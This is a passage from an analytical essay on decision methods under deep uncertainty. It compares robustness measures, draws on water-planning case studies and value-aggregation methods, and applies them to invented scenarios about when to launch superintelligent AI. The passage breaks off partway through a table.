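| Worst case (maximin) | The policy's lowest result | min over *s* of *f*(*x*, *s*) | the highest value |
| Largest regret | The furthest the policy falls behind the best one | max over *s* of *D*(*x*, *s*) | the lowest value |
| Percentile of regret | The regret that the policy stays within in *k* percent of futures | smallest *d* with *D*(*x*, *s*) ≤ *d* in at least *k* percent of futures | the lowest value |
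| Share of futures passed | How often the policy reaches the acceptability threshold *t* | (number of *s* with *f*(*x*, *s*) ≥ *t*) / *n* | the highest value |
| Equal-weight average | The mean result, with every future counted once | (1/*n*) · Σ *f*(*x*, *s*) | the highest value |

Suppose a developer could launch a superintelligent system now, test it for a year first, or pause for ten years. These invented scores run from 0 to 100.

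| Policy | Sound system, no rival near | Sound system, rival close behind | Sound system, slow medical gains | Flawed system, tests find part of the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 100 | 95 | 80 | 5 |
| Test for a year | 80 | 75 | 65 | 45 |
| Pause for ten years | 60 | 50 | 55 | 55 |

In the first future, the best available score is 100, so testing has a regret of 20 and pausing a regret of 40. The measures give these results with a threshold of 50 and the 75th percentile of regret.

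| Measure | Launch | Test | Pause | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 5 | 45 | 50 | Pause |
| Largest regret | 50 | 20 | 45 | Test |
| 75th percentile of regret | 0 | 20 | 40 | Launch |
| Share of futures passed | 75% | 75% | 100% | Pause |
| Equal-weight average | 70 | 66.25 | 55 | Launch |

Each policy ranks first on at least one measure. Launching ranks first on the 75th percentile of regret because that measure leaves out the worst quarter of each policy's regrets, which is where launching's disaster falls. Analysts more often use the 90th percentile, but even that can leave out a catastrophe that occurs in 5 percent of the futures.

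Under some measures, the choice of policy also depends on a number in the formula. Raising the threshold from 50 to 70 makes launching the best policy by share of futures passed, because launching then passes in three futures, testing in two and pausing in none. The economist Leonid Hurwicz's rule takes a weighted average of a policy's best and worst results, with more weight on the best result if the decision maker is more optimistic. It selects pausing if that weight is below 20 percent, testing if it is between 20 and 67 percent, and launching if it is higher.

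Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes (2024), in *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making*, describe the danger of "overfitting" to one measure of robustness and examine how well a choice made under one measure does when judged by another. Testing does fairly well across measures. It comes first or second on all five (tied with launching on one), so people who can't agree on a measure might settle on testing.

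### What happens in real planning problems

In *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?*, Herman, Reed and colleagues (2015) studied water utilities in North Carolina's Research Triangle. The utilities could restrict demand during droughts, transfer water to one another, save money for bad years or buy insurance. The researchers found that choices about method, including which measure of robustness to use, led to substantially different plans.

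The utilities wanted reliability above 99 percent, drought restrictions in fewer than 20 percent of years, and worst-case costs below 5 percent. Reed and Herman (2016), in *Problem framing challenges for water systems planning under change*, compared the plans that different measures would select. Only one measure, the share of futures in which a plan met several requirements at once, led to a plan that satisfied all three. This is good evidence that a measure can lead to a plan that fails its users' requirements. It is weaker evidence that this measure is the best in general, because the analysts had built the utilities' own requirements into it.

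The choice of robustness measure matters in some problems and hardly at all in others. In 2016, Giuliani and Castelletti compared five classic measures for Lake Como in Italy, where the operator has to keep the water low to protect Como from floods and high to supply farmers in summer. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, report that the comparison showed that a measure that doesn't suit the operator's attitude to risk can underestimate how well the system would perform. They also cite a 2007 study by Lempert and Collins in which expected utility, a precautionary rule and a regret-based measure gave similar results.

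To find out why, McPhail and colleagues divided the calculation into three steps. The analyst first keeps the results as they are, converts them to regrets, or marks them as passes and failures. She then chooses which futures to use, such as the worst one, a few percentiles or all of them. Finally, she combines the numbers, usually with an average but sometimes with a measure of how much they vary. If one policy beats another in every future, all five measures in the table above will rank it at least as high, so the measures can disagree about two policies only when each does better than the other in at least one future.

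McPhail and colleagues then ranked 72 water supply plans for Adelaide, Australia, across 125 futures, 19 ways of operating Lake Como across 28 futures, and 11 flood protection plans for an imaginary Dutch river, the Waas, across 3,000 futures. For each pair of measures, they calculated how often both gave the same order for two plans.

| Measures compared | Adelaide, supply | Como, floods | Como, irrigation | Waas, damage | Waas, casualties |
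|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest regret and 90th percentile of regret | 97% | 97% | 96% | 98% | 96% |
| Largest regret and average | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Worst case and average | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Worst case and best case | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% | 82% |

Maximin did badly in Adelaide because many of the plans had zero reliability in their worst future, so it ranked them as equal. An AI analysis could easily have the same problem. If the sample includes a future in which everyone dies whatever the developer does, every policy has the same worst case and maximin can't distinguish between them.

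The last step of the calculation had the most influence. Measures that summed or averaged results, or used a single result, mostly agreed. A measure of how sharply peaked a policy's results were agreed with the average on only 9 to 47 percent of pairs.

Two robustness measures can agree on 95 percent of comparisons between plans and still lead to different decisions. Adelaide's 72 plans form 2,556 pairs, so measures with that level of agreement disagree on about 128 pairs, some of which may include the best plan. The comparison also left out the share of futures passed, so its high percentages don't show how closely that measure agrees with the others.

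McPhail and colleagues recommend pass shares for firm requirements, such as a city's need for water, and regret when the concern is overspending. They suggest giving more attention to extreme futures when failure would be severe. Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt (2016), in *How robust is a robust policy?*, had found little guidance on choosing a measure and favored using several together. The advice is sensible for one planning agency, but parties to a dispute may have trouble following it because they often disagree about how cautious to be.

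### Regret depends on the other options

Suppose someone proposes replacing the developer's system with a design that scores 95 in the fourth future and 10 in each of the others. It averages 31 and passes in only one future, so nobody wants it. But it raises the best available score in the fourth future from 55 to 95, which increases every other policy's regret there by 40 points.

| Policy | Largest regret before | Largest regret after |
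|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 50 | 90 |
| Test for a year | 20 | 50 |
| Pause for ten years | 45 | 45 |
| Different design | – | 90 |

Pausing becomes the policy with the lowest maximum regret, although none of the original scores has changed. A person who wanted a pause could therefore get one by proposing a design that nobody would choose. The other three measures don't use regret, so they would still rank the original policies in the same order.

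Mogensen and Thorstad regard this as a serious fault. They appeal to the economist Amartya Sen's condition that a winning option must still win when a losing one is removed. Policy choices are especially vulnerable to this fault because an analyst can divide one policy into any number of versions. Lempert and colleagues had defended regret by arguing that decision makers don't want to look foolish later compared with the options they rejected. Mogensen and Thorstad think that keeping irrelevant options from affecting the choice should matter much more.

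They also argue that regret is a poor way to recognize a catastrophe. If a runaway greenhouse effect made Earth uninhabitable and no policy could have prevented it, every policy would have zero regret, but people would still call the result a catastrophe. They therefore prefer a fixed threshold that doesn't depend on which policies are available. Regret still seems useful for showing a group what it might give up by being cautious, if everyone has agreed on the list of options beforehand.

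### The share of futures depends on the sample

With a threshold of 70, launching passes in three of the four futures and testing in two. If the analyst adds two futures in which tests find the whole flaw, and launching scores 5 and testing 75 in each, then testing passes in four of six futures and launching in three. The ranking reverses even if everyone still thinks a flaw is as likely as before.

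The town's dam lost its lead over the large plant in the same way when the analyst widened the range of river flows. Reed and Herman found that demand growth affected success in the Research Triangle more than the water supply did. An analyst who had varied only the climate would have left the biggest threat out of the pass shares.

In 1972, Rosenhead and his colleagues showed that choosing by the share of acceptable outcomes is equivalent to maximizing expected utility if every listed outcome is equally probable and utility is 1 for an acceptable outcome and 0 for any other. So a person who uses this share to avoid assigning probabilities has in effect assigned equal ones. The equal-weight average also assumes equal probabilities, but it takes the size of each result into account. If the parties can't defend how the analyst drew the sample, they have little reason to accept a ranking based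 on either measure.

### The case for acceptable results

*What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) proposes "robust satisficing" as a standard of rational choice when probabilities are too uncertain for maximizing expected utility. Under this standard, a person decides what result would be good enough and chooses the option that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances.

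The philosopher John Broome gives the opposite advice for climate policy. Even when the evidence doesn't settle the probabilities, he thinks people should make their best guesses and maximize expected value, because expected value theory is so well founded. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that the best policy under one guess may be disastrous under other probabilities that the evidence also allows.

Many philosophers deal with this by using a set of probability distributions instead of one, sometimes pictured as a committee in which each member holds a different distribution. For the launch decision, suppose the members' probabilities of a flaw are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, and each member divides the remaining probability equally among the three sound futures. Launching has the highest expected score for members who put the probability of a flaw below 31 percent, testing for those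 between 31 and 65 percent, and pausing for those above 65 percent.

Several existing rules use such a committee, and Mogensen and Thorstad object to each. One permits any policy that is best for at least one member, which here permits all three. A stricter rule permits only a policy that is best for every member, which here rules out all three. A third compares the policies' lowest expected scores, which are 5 for launching, 45 for testing and 55 for pausing. It selects pausing, but only because of the member who is certain of a flaw. Under each rule, one or two members can determine the result however many others disagree.

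Robust satisficing instead counts the members for whom a policy's expected score is good enough. If 60 is good enough, testing satisfies 47 percent of the committee, launching satisfies 37 percent, and pausing satisfies nobody.

One could also measure robustness without a threshold, by counting the committee members for whom each policy is best. Pausing would then win narrowly, with 35 percent of the committee against 33 for testing and 31 for launching. But if someone replaced the pause with two nearly identical versions, its supporters would split between them and testing would win. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this measure to an election in which each voter can name only one candidate. Counting everyone who finds a policy acceptable is like approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like, so similar policies don't take votes from each other.

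Other voting methods may be better still, including ones that need no threshold. The choice of threshold also has a large effect. If the threshold is an expected score of 50, every member accepts pausing, 82 percent accept testing and 48 percent accept launching.

A critic might add that someone who settles for "good enough" could choose a policy that does worse than another acceptable one in every future. Mogensen and Thorstad answer that robust satisficing can serve as a minimum requirement, and that people can then use other reasons to choose among the policies that meet it.

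### Whether probabilities already do the work

Counting committee members requires weighting them, and a believer in expected value can ask where the weights come from. If they represent how likely each member is to be right, the members' probabilities average into a single one, as Savage pointed out. Here the average probability of a flaw is 50 percent, which gives expected scores of 48 for launching, 59 for testing and 55 for pausing. Testing has the highest expected score, so no threshold is needed to select it.

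Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a way out, based on a view of imprecise probability in which poor evidence supports a whole set of distributions and none of them is uniquely correct. The weights then measure how much of the set favors a policy, not the probability that somebody is right. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure that this will persuade people, partly because writers on deep uncertainty often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that correct ones exist. RDM analysts usually count futures, and Mogensen and Thorstad concede that their suggestion doesn't help in that case, because exactly one future will happen.

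The critics seem right that robust satisficing still needs weights. Its defenders are right that a single best guess can hide how fragile a choice is, but the parties could see that fragility from the expected scores alone. They could then argue about the dividing lines at 31 and 65 percent without counting anything, as the town's council could about its line at 28 percent.

Mogensen and Thorstad also note that nobody can yet judge the methods by their long-run success, because the methods are recent and the policies in question will take decades or longer to play out. They think the case for robust satisficing has to rest mainly on intuitions about good decisions.

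### How bad a failure is

At a threshold of 50, launching and testing each fail in one of the four futures, so they have the same pass share. But launching scores 5 where it fails, while testing scores 45. If 5 means that nearly everyone dies and 45 means a serious accident followed by recovery, few people would consider the two policies equally safe.

Helgeson describes the same loss of information in an example about Boston's reservoirs, where planners want at least a 95 percent chance of meeting demand in full in any year. They can sort future climates into "wet enough" and "too dry", so scientists need to judge only how likely each group is. But a climate that lowers that chance to 94 percent goes into the same group as one that lowers it to 50 percent. Helgeson sees this as giving up some ability to tell outcomes apart in exchange for more credible scientific advice, although the planners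 can set the threshold where the distinction matters most to them.

An analyst can recover some of the information lost by using a single threshold if she adds a second one for catastrophe. With the second threshold set at 20, launching fails in one future and the other policies fail in none. She can also report the average shortfall, which is how far a policy falls below the threshold, averaged over all futures, with a shortfall of zero in futures where the policy passes. At a threshold of 50, the average shortfall is 11.25 points for launching, 1.25 for testing and zero for pausing.

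The shortfall is useful only if people accept the scale used to calculate it. Someone who counts future generations might place extinction thousands of points below a serious accident, while someone who counts only the living would place it much closer. Mogensen and Thorstad set such disagreements aside, so their defense applies only to uncertainty about facts.

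## Ways to put conflicting values into the analysis

Analysts have four main ways to include disagreements about values. They can sample the weights on different goals, keep a separate score for each party, build rival versions of the problem, or model whole worldviews that combine values with beliefs. An invented choice about AI shows how these methods differ. Ruth counts only people alive now, Omar counts the whole future, and they agree on the following forecasts.

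| Policy | Expected years of life for each person now alive | Chance of a good long-term future |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 600 | 50% |
| Test for a year | 840 | 72% |
| Pause for thirty years | 520 | 90% |
| Never launch | 40 | 50% |

Ruth wants to test for a year, and Omar wants the thirty-year pause.

### Sampling the weights

The analyst can treat the weight on each goal as one more uncertain factor. She first rescales each column so that its worst entry is 0 and its best is 100. Testing then scores 100 for Ruth and 55 for Omar, and pausing scores 60 and 100. If Ruth's column gets a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and Omar's gets 1 − *w*, testing scores 55 + 45*w* and pausing scores 100 − 40*w*. Pausing is better whenever *w* is below 0.53, so it wins in 53 percent of evenly sampled weightings. Its largest regret is 40 points, compared with 45 for testing, so it is also the choice under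 the regret rule.

Iverson (2012), in *Communicating Trade-offs amid Controversial Science*, studied a similar problem in climate policy, where stakeholders need a common target but experts disagree about which scientific model is right. According to Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, Iverson used the DICE model to find the policy that minimizes the largest regret across three unknowns. Two were factual questions about how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles and how much damage the warming does. The third was the weight given to environmental or growth objectives. Iverson describes the choice as a balance between two objectives, each close to the main concern of one side in the debate, so the study also partly resembles keeping separate scores.

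Climate models also contain less obvious value weights. DICE weights well-being next year at 98.5 percent of well-being this year, while the economist Nicholas Stern argued on ethical grounds for 99.9 percent. Well-being a century from now therefore gets 22 percent of the weight of present well-being under the first figure and 90 percent under the second. An analyst could sample between these figures as easily as she samples climate sensitivity. Unlike climate sensitivity, though, which scientists may one day measure, the right weight for future well-being can't be found by measurement.

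The main objection to sampling values is that a policy's winning under 90 percent of weightings doesn't give Ruth a reason to accept it, because she already has a weighting and rejects the others. A council has no similar problem with a dam that works in 90 percent of plausible river flows, since that result is some reason to expect the dam to work. Ruth's complaint is that the pause would shorten each living person's expected life by 320 years compared with testing, and the pause's winning in 53 percent of the samples doesn't answer it. The percentage also depends on the range sampled. If the analyst samples Ruth's weight only between 0.5 and 1, testing wins 94 percent of the time.

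The samples are more useful for finding which disagreements matter. *Embedding (Some) Benefit-Cost Concepts Into Decision Support Processes with Deep Uncertainty* (2014) proposes starting with a wide range of ethical and factual views, finding the combinations that change the ranking of policies, and seeking agreement on actions that hold up under many of those views. Ruth and Omar would learn that testing beats both launching now and never launching at every weight, so they could drop those two policies and argue only about the remaining two.

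### A separate score for each party

An analyst can avoid weights by giving each party its own outcome measure. She calculates how robust each policy is for each party, then shows the parties the policies where none of them can gain without another losing. The best evidence on what analysts can learn this way comes from the water utilities serving Raleigh, Durham, Cary and Chapel Hill in North Carolina's Research Triangle. Each utility can choose the risk of supply failure at which it restricts water use, such as 5 percent.

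Herman, Zeff and colleagues (2014), in *Beyond optimality*, examined how making one water utility's supply more robust affected the others. Trindade, Reed and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing regional drought vulnerabilities and multi-city robustness conflicts*, found that maximizing any one utility's robustness could strongly reduce that of the others. Gold and colleagues later studied the same region and, according to Disaster Risk Gateway's *Robustness Conflicts*, defined a strategy as containing a robustness conflict if it requires compromises that some of the cooperating parties find unacceptable.

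An invented example shows how this can happen. Northtown has a large reservoir and Southtown has a small one. Each city wants an adequate water supply in at least 80 percent of futures.

| Plan | Northtown | Southtown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northtown sells water freely | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Northtown keeps its reserve | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| Both cities restrict use early and share insurance | 86% | 84% | 85% |

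A regional planner who compared only the first two plans, and only by their averages, would choose free sales, and Northtown would run short in 30 percent of futures. The third plan satisfies both cities. Trindade and colleagues found real plans of this kind by including deeply uncertain factors in the computer search itself. Some of these plans made individual utilities and the whole region substantially more robust. The researchers recommend considering water transfers, financial protection and coordinated demand restrictions together, because the combination can reduce conflicts between the utilities.

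According to *Navigating Regional Robustness Conflicts* (2018), a regional plan can become vulnerable when one or more utilities fail to cooperate. For example, if Southtown delayed its restrictions to please its residents, Northtown would have to send it more water and might miss its own target.

The Triangle's utilities all want reliable water at a tolerable cost and have no deep moral disagreement, but they still conflict because their reservoirs and customers differ. Conflicts between parties who disagree about whose lives count are likely to be at least as serious, and those parties may have nothing like water or money to trade.

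Separate scores also leave a list of candidate policies instead of selecting one, and adding parties can lengthen it. With only Ruth and Omar, testing and pausing remain. If an 85-year-old who may not survive a year of testing joins them, launching now returns to the list because it is best for him. Apart from ties, a new party never removes a policy from the list, so with enough parties almost every policy may be on it.

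### Rival versions of the problem

Giving a party its own measure doesn't help if the measure fails to capture what the party wants. Quinn, Reed and colleagues (2017), in *Rival framings*, found an example on the Red River in Vietnam. The operators of its four largest reservoirs have to generate electricity, supply farms and protect Hanoi from floods. Fuller reservoirs produce more power but leave less room to catch floodwater before it reaches the city's 13.4-meter-high dikes.

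The researchers framed the problem in four ways, each with different measures of success. Vietnam's agriculture ministry wanted cautious policies, especially on flooding, so one framing was based on the worst case. For this framing, the researchers ran each policy through fifty simulated 20-year river records, averaged the flood damage within each record, and judged the policy by the worst of the fifty averages. The penalty for high water rose very steeply above 11.25 meters.

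Another framing used 1,000 single-year records and judged each policy by the result that only 1 percent of the years exceeded. For flooding, this was the height of a 100-year flood. A third kept the 100-year flood measure but averaged the results for power, farm water and how long high water took to recede. The fourth added a penalty for policies whose power production varied from year to year.

Quinn and colleagues used a computer to search for good policies under each framing, then scored every policy by the measures from all four framings, using both the original river records and a new set 100 times as large. Several policies from the worst-case framing failed to protect Hanoi from a 100-year flood but did well on hydropower under every framing. The worst-case measure was meant to make operators especially careful about floods, but it led to policies that favored hydropower instead.

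Averaging caused much of the problem, because dry years could hide a catastrophe. A year with 100 units of damage followed by 19 dry years has the same average as 20 years with 5 units each. The framing based on the 100-year flood did lead to policies that protected the city, though they produced less power. If the ministry had seen only its own framing, it might have chosen a dangerous policy, believing it was the safest. An analysis of AI policies could go wrong in a similar way if it scored them by expected years of life and, as Haggstrom suspects, most living people don't want to maximize that.

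Quinn and colleagues gave the framings different goals and attitudes to risk, but used the same model of the river for all of them. They also assumed that future river flows would follow the same statistical pattern as past ones. An analyst could go further and give each party its own model, but this would take a lot of computing, since the four searches already took about 2.1 million hours. More framings would reveal more hidden biases, but the parties would still have to decide which framing to act on.

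### Whole worldviews

People's values and factual beliefs often go together. Someone who cares about nature may also think that nature is fragile, while someone who values enterprise may expect nature to recover. Lempert and Turner (2020), in *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support*, therefore modeled worldviews that combine values and beliefs. They used a version of the lake problem, the same problem Bartholomew and Kwakkel used to compare computer searches. In this version, new development would benefit some of the town's residents and harm others, and nobody knows the lake's exact tipping point.

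The three worldviews come from cultural theory, a school of anthropology. Hierarchists trust expert management, egalitarians see nature as fragile, and individualists want people to be free to build and trade. Each worldview has its own assumptions about the lake and its own goals. Hierarchists and individualists also share a preference for regulation that adapts to conditions:

regulation = *b* · (*x* − *x**) + *c* · *W*

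Here *x* is the current pollution, *x** is the target, and *W* is a warning that the lake is near its tipping point. The numbers *b* and *c* determine how strongly the town reacts to each. Egalitarians prefer a fixed level of regulation.

Lempert (2021) summarizes the procedure in *Decision Support for Wicked Problems*. The analyst runs a full RDM analysis for each worldview, then tests each worldview's preferred strategy under the assumptions and goals of the others. She puts the results in a "utopia-dystopia matrix", with a row for each strategy and a column for each worldview that might turn out to be true. A strategy of light regulation might do very well if the lake is as resilient as individualists expect, but ruin the lake if the egalitarians are right. Finally, she looks for strategies that do reasonably well in every column.

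Lempert and Turner had to redesign the policy to find a compromise. They added a rule that egalitarians would find more acceptable, which keeps regulation constant until development becomes clean enough, and then searched for versions that did well under several worldviews. Lempert concludes that RDM can suggest compromises across worldviews. But the study represented egalitarians with equations, so it shows that a compromise can exist in the model, not whether real people would accept it.

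A later attempt to rerun the study, *Value personas based quantitative decision support* (Schönwandt, Kahlen and Lichte, 2023), raises doubts about its details. The team entered the original parameters but got significantly different strategies. The egalitarians, for example, had only one good strategy instead of a range. The team used different optimization software and didn't know the original random seed. They also stopped each search after 10,000 steps, as the original study had, although their own tests suggested using at least 20,000 and showed that some searches needed about 80,000. Unfinished searches may therefore explain at least some of the difference.

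Schönwandt and colleagues also replaced the three worldviews with 49 "value personas", which combine high, medium and low concern for wealth, novelty, rules and nature. The personas' preferred strategies differed widely. All the personas that wanted fixed regulation had very poor economic results, but the researchers' own assumptions seem to have caused this. Strong concern for nature made a persona favor fixed regulation and also lowered the pollution level at which its lake tipped, which limited the economy. Such a model can't easily represent someone who loves nature but thinks the lake is sturdy. The same problem would arise with AI if an analyst assumed that everyone who gives weight to future generations also expects a high risk of catastrophe.

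*On Decision-Analytical Support for Wicked Policy Issues* (Linnerooth-Bayer, 2021) gives better evidence that groups with different worldviews can compromise. In a small Italian town threatened by landslides, researchers sorted the views from 43 interviews into three stories. The first was that industry on the mountain was to blame and the town should favor parks, hiking trails and organic gardens. The second was that heavier rain was to blame and the town should build some concrete barriers and holding ponds. The third was that money was limited and the town should use cost-benefit analysis, which might mean relocating the few homes in the most danger. Residents joined the group whose story was closest to their own view, and each group revised its story and designed a plan with technical experts. The three groups then negotiated a shared set of measures.

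Linnerooth-Bayer thinks such compromises last longer when nobody has to give up a worldview, because people who change their minds in a meeting often change them back when they return to their friends and colleagues. She also worries that complicated models could keep ordinary people from taking part. The Italian groups reached their agreement without Lempert and Turner's model, although she thinks it could have helped at the last stage.

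Language models may make such analyses easier to set up. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT to turn plain descriptions of the lake problem and an electricity market into working simulation models that included several perspectives. The models were acceptable after a few rounds of human correction. But if a language model drafts the description of a party's worldview, the party still needs to revise it, as the Italian residents did.

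If a worldview includes beliefs, somebody also has to decide which beliefs are too far from current science to allow, as Lempert and Turner note. Experts' estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe vary so widely that this test would exclude few of them. Omar might accept a compromise because it does well under Ruth's optimistic forecast, but his acceptance won't make the launch any safer if that forecast is wrong.

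### Putting the scores on a common scale

Lempert and Turner measured regret as the distance between a strategy's results and the nearest of the best results available under another worldview. The results include pollution, jobs and income, so the distance depends on how many dollars are treated as equal to one unit of pollution. Ruth and Omar have the same problem, because her column is in years and his is in percentages. If they can't agree on a policy directly, they need a way to compare her losses with his.

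The simplest method is to rescale by range, as the analyst did when she sampled the weights. With equal weights, pausing gets 160 points and testing gets 155, so Ruth gives way. But the range depends on the worst policy on the list. Suppose someone adds a reckless launch, which would give living people 120 expected years and the future a 10 percent chance. Nobody wants it, but it doubles Omar's range and halves the importance of every other difference in his column. Testing now gets 177.5 points and pausing still gets 160, so Omar gives way.

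The analyst could instead divide each person's scores by their standard deviation, which measures how far the scores typically lie from their average. William MacAskill and other philosophers have defended this method as a way to give each moral view an equal say. Ruth's standard deviation is 36 percent of her range and Omar's is 42 percent, so this method gives her preferences slightly more influence than rescaling by range does. On the original list of four policies, testing wins by 1.56 to 1.53. But if the analyst lists "never launch" twice, as a treaty and as a national law, the standard deviations change and pausing wins.

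Bargaining theory doesn't require a common scale. In 1950 John Nash proposed that two bargainers should choose the option with the largest product of their gains, each measured from what that person would get if the talks failed. Measuring Omar's gains in lives instead of percentages would multiply every product by the same number, so the choice would stay the same.

The result depends instead on what happens without an agreement. If the developer would launch now, testing gives Ruth 240 more years and Omar 22 more percentage points, a product of 5,280. Pausing would leave Ruth worse off than no agreement, so she refuses it. If nobody may launch without an agreement, pausing has the higher product, at 480 × 40 = 19,200, compared with 800 × 22 = 17,600 for testing. The law on who may launch therefore determines which of them gives way. That may describe politics realistically, but it gives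 the losing side no moral reason to accept the outcome.

A moral parliament is an imaginary assembly in which each moral view has delegates. Bostrom described it in 2009, drawing on work with the philosopher Toby Ord, as a way for one person to decide while unsure which view is right. The person gives each view seats in proportion to how likely it seems to be right, and the delegates negotiate and vote. Under ordinary majority rule, a view with 60 percent of the seats would win every vote, so Bostrom has the delegates negotiate as if each policy's chance of adoption equaled its share of the votes.

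Suppose Ruth's view has 60 seats and Omar's has 40. If they don't compromise, the delegates expect a 60 percent chance of testing and a 40 percent chance of pausing. That gamble is worth 712 years to Ruth's side and a 79 percent chance of a good future to Omar's. Both sides would prefer a five-year testing program that offered 780 years and 82 percent. If the analyst adds this program to the original four policies, it also ranks first whether the analyst scales by range, scales by standard deviation or uses Nash's rule with either default. Searching for a better policy can therefore matter more than choosing a scale, though such a policy may not exist.

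When the seats represent real people rather than one person's doubts, somebody has to decide how to assign them. Assigning seats in proportion to the number of supporters would leave a small group of impartialists with little influence. Giving every view the same number of seats would encourage people to split one view into several.

### When one side's stakes are astronomical

If the analyst adds up lives without rescaling, Ruth has no influence on the result, as with Barnett's ten-year delay. At the same estimate of 10²³ future lives, the difference of 18 percentage points between testing and pausing is worth 1.8 × 10²² lives to Omar. Ruth's eight billion people would lose 320 years each, or about 2.6 × 10¹² years of life in total.

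Rescaling by range or standard deviation prevents this, and so does bargaining. But Omar can object that his number is large because he believes far more is at stake than Ruth does. In his view, choosing a scale that gives her 320 years about the same influence as his 18 points means rejecting that belief before the discussion starts. Ruth can answer that if larger claims bring more influence, anyone could outweigh them both by claiming that 10⁴⁰ lives are at stake.

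Ruth's answer seems stronger when people disagree with each other, because citizens usually have an equal say however much they think is at stake. It is weaker for one person who is unsure which standard is right, since that person has no other citizens to treat fairly and may want the size of the stakes to count. An analyst therefore needs to know whether she is advising a group that disagrees or a single decision maker who is unsure.

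A parliament offers a middle course if it votes on many questions. Omar's delegates have a large stake in the launch, so they could give up their votes on taxes, schools and roads in return for support on it. But they would have nothing to trade if the launch were the only question.

Very large numbers also make a measure unstable. In the Red River study, the worst-case flood measure had no upper limit, so it got worse as the researchers added river records, and the policies' ranking on flooding changed. If Omar counts lives, one sampled future with a civilization a million times larger than in the others can determine his average. The table avoids this by recording only the chance of a good future. That is also a kind of rescaling, and a strict impartialist might reject it because it treats every good future as equally valuable.

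### Acceptable policies and right ones

Parties can avoid a common scale if each sets its own threshold for an acceptable policy. Suppose Ruth requires at least 500 expected years and Omar requires at least a 70 percent chance of a good future. Of the four original policies, testing and pausing both pass. If Omar raises his requirement to 75 percent, only pausing passes, and if Ruth instead raises hers to 550 years, only testing does. Each therefore has a reason to exaggerate, but if both do, none of the four passes, though the five-year program still would.

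Helgeson observes that applied methods for deep uncertainty often have no clear rule for ranking policies, and that their users say little about what makes a choice rational. An analyst can learn from a threshold that a party cares most about doing at least that well, but not whether the party ought to want more or whether someone who wasn't consulted has a stronger claim.

A policy can be wrong even if everyone negotiating it finds it acceptable. Two towns might agree to dump their waste in a river because it is cheap and harms neither of them, but the policy is wrong if it poisons a village downstream that had no part in the talks. People who don't exist yet can't take part either, so they depend on someone like Omar to speak for them. A policy can also be right when some people find it unacceptable, as slaveholders found abolition.

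An acceptable policy can still be worth having, because people are more likely to keep an agreement they can live with. But if Omar's standard is correct, a year of testing lowers the chance of a good future by 18 percentage points compared with the pause, and his consent doesn't reduce that loss.

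## A worked test on the timing of superintelligence

The forecasts that Ruth and Omar shared were invented one at a time. A short formula can produce a forecast for any launch date, so an analyst can run several of the methods on the same numbers. The model below is only an illustration, with round numbers as inputs, one developer, one decision and no rivals.

### The model

If the developer launches after *t* years, the chance of catastrophe is *P* · *e*^(−*kt*), where *P* is the risk of launching today and *k* is the yearly rate at which safety work reduces it. Bostrom's timing formula gives the expected years of life, with *P*, *k* and *m* replacing *p*₀, *r* and *m*₀. Life expectancy after a successful launch is again 1,400 years.

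The impartial score is the chance that humanity survives until the launch and that the launch then succeeds. With a yearly background risk of extinction *h*, it is

*e*^(−*ht*) · (1 − *P* · *e*^(−*kt*))

Three parties judge the launch date. An elderly national leader uses the personal standard and has about ten years left to live, so his *m* is 1/10. Ruth uses the average person's *m* of 1/40, and Omar uses the impartial score with *h* set to 0.1 percent.

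Published estimates of the danger support a wide range of values for *P*. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent, a forecasting group's estimate of 25 percent for an AI takeover by 2100, and the AI Futures Project's estimate of 75 percent for development at full speed. These estimates cover different events and periods, so they give only a rough range. The first run below uses 20 percent and the second uses 80 percent.

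### Moderate risk and steady progress

Let *P* be 20 percent and *k* be 0.1, so that safety work removes almost a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The leader does best with an immediate launch, Ruth with a delay of three and a half months, and Omar with a delay of 30 years. To compare them, the analyst divides each party's score by the highest score that party could get from any delay.

| Delay | Risk at launch | Leader | Ruth | Omar |
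|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| 5 years | 12% | 67% | 97% | 91% |
| 10 years | 7% | 43% | 91% | 95% |
| 30 years | 1% | 7% | 60% | 100% |

At an acceptability threshold of 80 percent, all three parties accept launching at once or after any delay of up to 2.9 years. At 90 percent, Ruth and Omar both accept any delay between about 4 and 10½ years, but the leader rejects every delay longer than 1.4 years, so no delay satisfies all three.

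The highest threshold that all three can meet is between 86 and 87 percent, with a delay of just under two years. Ruth gets more than 99 percent of her best result with that delay. A pass-or-fail test at 80 percent can't distinguish it from an immediate launch because both pass, even though Omar gains over three points from waiting and Ruth loses almost nothing. A rule that minimizes the largest proportional loss would select the delay.

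### What a loss of 17 percent means

Omar's 83 percent reflects a lower chance of a good future rather than a future that is 17 percent poorer. Launching at once gives an 80 percent chance of a good future, compared with 96 percent after 30 years, so Omar would be accepting a 16-percentage-point higher risk of no future at all.

For the leader, a 17 percent loss is about 190 of his 1,120 expected years. The two losses look equal only because the analyst rescaled them, and Omar has good reason to object. If he insists on 99 percent of his best result, he needs a delay of about 19 years, which leaves Ruth with 77 percent of hers and the leader with 19 percent of his. The apparent agreement at 80 percent therefore depends on a decision to treat the same percentage as acceptable for everyone.

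The result also depends on the background risk, *h*. If *h* were 1 percent a year instead of 0.1 percent, Omar's best delay would fall from 30 years to about 8, and an immediate launch would give him 95 percent of his best result. All three parties would then accept an immediate launch even at the 90 percent threshold. Omar's values are the same in both cases, so part of the apparent moral dispute here is a disagreement about how likely nuclear war and engineered plagues are.

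### High risk and slow progress

Now let *P* be 80 percent and *k* be 0.02, so that safety work removes only about 2 percent of the remaining risk each year.

| Delay | Risk at launch | Leader | Ruth | Omar |
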